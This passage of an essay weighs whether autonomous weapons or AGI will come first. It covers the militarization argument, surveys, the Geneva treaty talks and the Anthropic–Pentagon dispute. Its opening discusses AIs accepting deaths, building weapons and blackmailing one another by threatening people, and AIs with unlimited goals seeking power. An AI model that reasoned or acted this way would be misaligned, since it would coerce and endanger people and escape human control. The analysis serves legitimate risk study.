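A benevolent AI would reason the same way, because it couldn't protect everyone from a dangerous AI without a way to stop it. It would prefer not to hurt anybody, but it might accept some deaths if it thought billions of lives depended on winning.

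Even two benevolent AIs could threaten each other. Each could show the other its program code to prove it was friendly, but the code might be fake. If they couldn't trust each other, they might both build weapons just in case, as rival states do. Since both would care about people, each could also try to blackmail the other by threatening to hurt people.

Turchin and Denkenberger used "militarization" very broadly, to mean any instrument that can kill an opponent or change the opponent's will without negotiation. An AI that hacked a rival's computers would count even if it had no robots. The size of an AI's lead is important because an AI with close rivals would need more destructive weapons than one with a huge lead, which might disarm everyone without killing anyone. They calculated that if a thousand teams built AGI at random times within one year, the second AI would arrive about eight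 hours after the first. They admitted that most existing teams were not trying to build AGI. With ten serious teams, the average gap would be about a month.

All of this depends on the AI having goals with no clear limit. "Make as many happy people as possible" has no limit, so more power always helps. An AI that has to manage one hospital's medicines for a year on a fixed budget has no obvious use for an army. Thousands of limited AIs that design drugs, write software and run factories could still transform the world without any of them trying to rule it. Turchin and Denkenberger were therefore too quick to reply that an AI without the aim of world domination would have little effect on world events and could be ignored.

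Their second reply is better. If just one powerful AI has the goal of ruling the world, a limited AI must either take up military goals for a while or lose to it. But this is true only if that AI is strong enough to beat everyone else combined. A limited AI could also leave defence to governments, as most companies do. The reply is a good reason to prevent people from building AIs with unlimited goals, but it doesn't show that all advanced AI must become military.

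It may also be hard to set the limits correctly. An AI told to make *certain* that one hospital never runs out of medicine could always reduce the remaining chance of failure by acquiring more money, land or influence. A safe limit would have to cover how hard the AI tries as well as what it is trying to do.

This argument is especially awkward for Goertzel, who hoped for a benevolent superhuman AI that could do good on a world scale. That sort of AI is the most likely to need power over everyone else. In 2012 he proposed an "AI nanny", a superintelligence with limited powers and international control that would prevent more dangerous AIs from appearing. Turchin and Denkenberger listed it among the peaceful alternatives to military AI. But the nanny would need some way to force an unwilling government or company to stop, which would make it military by Turchin and Denkenberger's own definition,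 so developing AGI before battlebots might only change who builds the battlebots.

### What experts thought of a military developer

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at the AGI conference in March 2009, nine months before Goertzel published his post. Participants were asked to imagine that the first AI able to pass for a human in conversation came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company seeking profit. For each case, they estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity.

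Four of the 21 put it above 60% for all three developers. Only four gave the same figure for all three, so the other 17 thought it mattered at least somewhat who built the AI. But they disagreed about which developer was the most dangerous. Some worried mainly about the AI itself, and others about what people would do with it.

The survey shows that Goertzel's dislike of military AGI was not a consensus even among people who shared his interest in building AGI, but it is weak evidence about who was right. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive. Most respondents also doubted that an extra $100 billion a year would speed up AGI much, and several thought it would slow things down. That judgement looks poor now, since Hendrycks and colleagues cited a correlation of over 95% between the computing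 power used for AI models and their scores on standard tests, and computing power is expensive.

The participants imagined a military project but did not estimate how likely one was. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports forecasts on that question from six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy, who met online for three hours. This group considered the first AI that makes AI research ten times faster, and assumed that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

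On average, they gave a 34% chance that such a project would build the AI first. The policy experts said 40% and the forecasters 28%. The average range of uncertainty ran from 11% to 61%. They divided the 34% as follows:

| Form of project | Chance |
|---|---|
| Government-led group of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised during the project | 4% |
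| Company legally compelled to build the AI | 3% |

If there was a government-led project, they gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it. Some argued that national security would be the main reason for such a project, and that the Pentagon has a large budget. Others replied that the Department of Energy has more supercomputers, and that military control might shut out foreign researchers. Multiplying the 34% chance that the first such AI comes from a government-led project by 46% gives a chance of about 16% that it comes from one under military or intelligence control.

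History suggests a higher figure. The organisers showed participants 35 earlier American technologies. Government-led projects had produced 78% of the very expensive ones but only 23% of past AI breakthroughs. Weighting all the categories of technology equally gave a 59% chance of a government-led AI project. A later look at the same cases suggested a 77% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it. Participants saw everything except that last figure, and raised their forecasts only slightly. They may have been right to trust the AI cases more, because companies already have the researchers and computers that a government would have to gather.

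Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire such an AI after a company had built it, once officials understood how important it was. The workshop's definition excluded that case. An army could therefore have the most powerful AI in the world a few months after its invention, even if no government led the project to build it.

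## Can anyone choose the order?

Governments could try to delay autonomous weapons by treaty, companies could refuse to help build them, and developers could speed up or slow down AGI. Goertzel thought a treaty would fail, so his hope that AGI would come first depended on building it quickly. Diplomats have since spent years trying to negotiate a treaty, without much success so far.

### Why Goertzel thought a ban would fail

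One speaker at the 2009 meeting wanted states to outlaw lethal decisions by AI, as they had outlawed chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers. Goertzel's doubts about the ban were practical. He had no moral objection to lethal robots as such, because he thought that if people may kill in extreme circumstances, they may also build robots to do it.

He didn't see where anyone could draw the line. Missiles and tanks would all have some kind of automatic control. A ban might stop a robot from deciding to kill but let it decide to enter a place where killing is the only rational choice, and he asked what that would accomplish.

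He also thought nobody could enforce even a clear rule. Rival countries won't let one another inspect their robots' hardware and software, so none could check which decisions a robot makes without a human. He expected this to be harder to check than the use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Diplomats now have a partial answer about where the line is, because they define an autonomous weapon by what it does rather than how it looks. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. By this definition, Goertzel's robot is an autonomous weapon if it can pick a target and fire once it arrives, no matter who decided to send it there.

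The definition is less helpful when a person approves each attack without understanding it. An operator with half a second to veto an automatic gun is technically involved in the decision. A treaty would have to specify how much time and information the operator needs, which is much harder to write down.

### Banning some weapons and not others

States could avoid part of this problem by banning particular classes of weapon. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who estimated the cost of small killer drones, wants to start by banning weapons that target people, because they are easy to abuse and give major powers little military advantage. Under his plan, guns that shoot down missiles would remain legal, and states would negotiate over weapons that fall between these two kinds. The Red Cross similarly wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people or behave unpredictably, and to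 restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

A ban based on what a weapon targets would leave large gaps. A ban on targeting people might not have covered the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, because it was looking for things like propane tanks. It might also not cover drones that attack trucks, even though they kill the drivers too.

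Another option is to set a minimum size for autonomous weapons that attack people. Inspectors can weigh a drone without reading its code, and larger drones cost more and are harder to transport in the numbers needed for a mass killing. But a size limit would still allow most of the attack drones in Ukraine, so it would do little to change whether military robots or AGI comes first. People could also tie a small bomb to a hobby drone.

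### Checking hardware instead of code

The Zaporizhzhia drone is also a counterexample to Goertzel's point about inspection. Ukraine learned a lot about the Russian weapon's autonomy from its missing antennas and unencrypted memory, without Russia's permission.

This method works only after someone has used the weapon, and Russia could encrypt the memory next time or fit an antenna that does nothing. It also can't show much about a machine that works both with and without a pilot, or one that a software upgrade could make autonomous. Hardware checks would therefore work better for a ban on weapons that nobody can recall after launch than for a ban on all autonomy.

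Hendrycks and colleagues proposed AI inspectors for AI laboratories. Such inspectors might also be able to check a weapon's code without revealing it to a rival, but an army could install different software the day after the inspection.

How thorough the checks must be depends on how much damage cheating could do. In Bostrom's terms, drones are more like ozone-destroying chemicals than self-copying nanobots, because a ban on them could still work despite a little cheating. A secret stock of a thousand killer drones could cause a massacre but couldn't threaten humanity, and a stock large enough to kill millions would need factories and warehouses that are hard to hide. The main loophole is that an army could openly build remote-controlled drones and later change their software to make them autonomous. Armies are already buying enough drones for this to be a problem.

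So Goertzel was probably right that nobody could enforce a ban on all autonomy in weapons. His argument is weaker against narrow bans, where some cheating would be tolerable. These can still fail because the countries with the largest weapons programmes may refuse to sign.

### The talks in Geneva

States have mostly discussed the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and the blinding lasers the speaker mentioned in 2009. Members decide by consensus, so any one can block a new protocol.

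In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by 2026, according to a United Nations record of the decision. They deliberately left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group would meet ten days a year. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained that this fell far short of negotiating an actual outcome (Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*).

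The experts made more progress than that complaint suggested. At the start of their first session of 2026, just over 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text. A week later, after a group of African states joined them, there were more than 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members of the convention among these states, about half of the convention's members. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text that defines these weapons (Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)).

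In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. That is a large majority, but Assembly resolutions can't force a state to give up a weapon. Support has also barely changed since 2023, when 164 states backed the committee's first resolution on the subject.

The review conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026. Before it began, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*).

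Russia seems to have done the most to weaken the result. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and diplomats told Reuters that negotiators then spent hours on a few words. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua, which cited the Guardian. It has also tested a fully autonomous system against Russian forces. These positions are compatible, since a country at war may want a common rule but be unwilling to give up a weapon unless others do too.

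China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It later defined the weapons it considered unacceptable so narrowly that a treaty banning only those would leave almost every drone now in development legal. To meet the definition, a weapon would have to be, among other things, impossible to stop once started and able to learn and expand its own abilities.

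The conference gave the experts two more years, and they can now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

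The date of any protocol matters more to the order of arrival than its wording. The experts are due to finish in 2028, and governments would then still have to adopt and ratify a protocol. Autonomous weapons could be widespread by about 2028 on the schedules that the US Army and Russia seem to be following. So the Geneva talks are very unlikely to delay these weapons until AGI arrives, unless that happens extremely soon. The talks could still affect which weapons armies buy and how many.

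Some observers and former officers want states to consider talks outside the convention, where no single country would have a veto. Many governments concluded the 1997 treaty against landmines this way, without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could shrink the market for them and make them less respectable. But the largest military powers would be free to keep developing them, and members that feel threatened can leave. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, mainly because of Russia.

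### Is a weapons treaty practice for governing AGI?

Aguirre and others have argued for restraining autonomous weapons partly because doing so would prepare governments for AGI. Rivals fear falling behind in both technologies, and both encourage secrecy and can become hard to predict or control. Early versions are dangerous because they make mistakes, and later ones because they are so capable.

Civilian bodies that write rules for AI usually leave out military matters because that makes agreement easier. On this argument, diplomats are getting no practice at negotiating over military uses, which would be the hardest part of an agreement on AGI. Autonomous weapons look like a good place to start, since most AI researchers oppose an arms race in them and the public also dislikes them.

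One of several objections from critics who also worry about AGI is that a company may build AGI to do science or sell services, in which case a treaty about warfare is a poor model. The workshop forecasts on US government involvement support this objection, since they imply only about a 16% chance that a military or intelligence project builds the first AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

Another objection is that governments and AI companies would learn the wrong lesson from a poor treaty. Suppose states agree to keep a human in the loop, and armies comply by having someone click "confirm" all day. Governments would have practised writing a rule that looks strict but changes nothing. AI companies might conclude that regulators burden them for no benefit, and fight later rules that matter more. The critics wanted to see a workable proposal before anyone campaigned for a treaty.

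Aguirre replied that one agreement usually makes the next one easier, and that he saw no reason to think governments have a limited supply of goodwill. He pointed to the 1972 convention against biological weapons as a success, but its record is mixed. Most countries gave up an entire class of weapon, but the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme for years after signing. That would be an alarming precedent for AGI, where a single secret project might cause a disaster.

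The record so far offers only modest support for the practice argument. In thirteen years of talks, a figure reported by LB.ua, states have agreed on a description of the weapons but not on any binding limit. The lesson for AGI, if any, is probably to avoid a forum in which each of 128 states has a veto.

But the failure isn't strong evidence that AGI talks would fail too. An AGI agreement would need fewer signatures, because only a few companies and countries can build the most advanced AI, while dozens of countries can build an attack drone with a $249 computer. Inspectors could also look for the huge data centres that the most advanced AI needs, which satellites can see. On the other hand, governments may find it much harder to give up AGI than a particular kind of drone, because they may expect AGI to determine who dominates the world. Practice in negotiating over a less valuable technology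 wouldn't remove that difficulty.

### Do visible robots warn people about AGI?

A commenter in the reading group for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggested that progress in robotics might make people take AI risk more seriously. People can now watch on their phones as drones hunt soldiers, which is a rough test of the idea.

The drones have alarmed the UN secretary-general, the pope and the Red Cross, who have all called for binding rules on weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argued for a new protocol on the grounds that the weapons already exist and that users may not know who or what they will strike. The UN human rights office worried about accountability and about armed groups and criminals getting the weapons. These concerns would be just as serious if AGI were impossible.

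That could support the objection that robots distract people from the larger danger. A voter who has learned to fear armed drones may think the problem is solved once a human must approve each shot, even though an AGI could do great harm without a weapon. But there is little evidence that concern about drones has reduced concern about AGI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complained instead that superintelligence was getting the attention autonomous weapons deserved.

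A contract did bring the two subjects together in public in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI in fully autonomous weapons.

### What happens when a company refuses

One company's refusal may achieve little. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google decided to give up its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and by 2026 it was using Palantir's Maven system in the war with Iran. Nobody knows whether Google's refusal delayed this by months or not at all.

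Anthropic's dispute went much further. The company had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who leads what is now called the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and it refused on the 26th. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion.

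Anthropic did allow Claude to be used for foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and weapons development (RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026). It objected to fully autonomous weapons because, it argued, present models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human (PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law*, 2026). This argument supports waiting, but only while models remain unreliable.

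The Pentagon replied that a supplier shouldn't decide how an army uses what it has bought. It also worried that Claude might not work when commanders needed it, because it had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages about violence. Relations got worse after Anthropic raised concerns about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

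The government then did much more than look for another supplier. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk. Two courts have since reached different results under different laws:

| Court | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | A law aimed at adversaries who sabotage military systems | For Anthropic. The judge found that the label was illegal and punished the company for its public statements |
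| Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 | A broader law that covers "any person" who could disrupt a system | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin called the label "illegal and baseless", according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The Washington judges said they did not disagree with her conclusions. But they thought that, under the law before them, a company that deliberately trains its AI to refuse certain tasks is manipulating how the product works, even if its intentions are noble. The dissenting judge thought this reading of "manipulate" was too broad.

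After the second ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review (Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

Anthropic's refusal probably did very little to delay military robots. Claude is far too large to run on a small drone, whose software mostly has to recognise objects and steer. A large language model would be more useful for planning attacks or directing many drones at once, and the Pentagon can look for one elsewhere. Anthropic also permits weapons development, but it is unclear whether this lets engineers use Claude to help design a drone that other software would fly.

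Even removing Claude from ordinary military work took time. In late March, the Pentagon was still using it to support the bombing of Iran, according to Washington Post reporting cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

The dispute may have more effect on who supplies AGI to the military. If the Pentagon keeps excluding companies that insist on limits, it will buy from companies that don't. The most cautious developers would then have the least influence over how armies use AGI. They could avoid this by giving up their limits, but that would make their caution less useful.

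The Washington ruling also creates a problem for people who want military robots to refuse unlawful orders. A robot that refuses only unlawful orders is compatible in principle with a contract for "all lawful uses", but someone has to decide what is lawful, often quickly, and the Pentagon objected to this kind of uncertainty about whether a machine will obey. A supplier that wants to build in such refusals might now have to persuade the buyer first or wait for Congress to require them.

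A refusal would be much more effective if every capable supplier joined it. That seems unlikely while the contracts are large and the companies compete. OpenAI lifted its ban on military uses in 2024, before any of this happened.

### Slowing AGI changes the order too

Slowing AGI also affects the order, even if the people who want to slow it aren't thinking about robots. If AGI comes later and armies carry on as before, military robots are more likely to come first, and people will live with them for longer before AGI arrives.

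Slowing AGI development would probably have little effect on military robots. The easiest way for governments to do this would be to restrict the largest data centres or the most expensive training runs. Attack drones need neither, because even a swarming aircraft like the V-Bat runs on modest chips. Armies could keep improving a drone's recognition software even if developers stopped training larger models.

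If states agreed to hold back only AGI, they might even compete harder in robots, shifting their military budgets towards drones. Similarly, after the 1922 Washington naval treaty limited battleships, the major navies built large cruisers instead.

The AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose autonomous weapons are widespread by 2028, and AGI would arrive in 2030 without a delay and in 2040 with one. The delay lengthens the period with robots but no AGI from two years to twelve. At a robot risk of 0.01% a year, the ten extra years would reduce humanity's chance of survival by about 0.1%. If AGI's arrival would otherwise have a 10% chance of going permanently wrong, the delay improves humanity's overall chances if safety work lowers that figure below about 9.9%. Even at a robot risk of 0.1% a year, safety work would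 only need to lower it below about 9.1%.

But armies would also have ten more years to build robots that a hostile AI or a coup plotter could use. If that raised the danger at AGI's arrival by half a percentage point, safety work would need to reduce it by about 0.6 points, assuming the lower robot risk. Ten years of serious work could plausibly do that, though it would be harder if most of the delay came from secrecy or sabotage instead of cooperation.

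The calculation also assumes that AGI and superintelligence arrive together. A delay that applied only to superintelligence could let AGI appear on schedule in 2030. Armies would then have ten years to design robots with AGI's help before superintelligence arrived. This would come closer to Goertzel's order, because AGI would arrive at almost the same time as widespread autonomous weapons, but it would also produce much more capable robot armies than he wanted.

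The best-known arguments for holding back advanced AI don't directly address this trade-off. Hendrycks and colleagues came closest. They discussed both drones and a stalemate over superintelligence, but didn't ask what harm a longer period with robots but without AGI would do. Amodei's January 2026 essay supported most military uses of AI by democracies. His company's refusal that February would limit only its own model's use in one kind of robot, and only while that model is unreliable.

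A plan to slow AGI could include limits on military robots without waiting for all 128 members of the convention to agree. The few governments needed to restrain AGI are also among the largest buyers of weapons, so they could negotiate both at once. For instance, they might agree not to track one another's missile submarines with underwater drones while the limits on AGI last. That would be difficult to verify, but both sides would have something to lose from a violation, because it could also end the limits on AGI.
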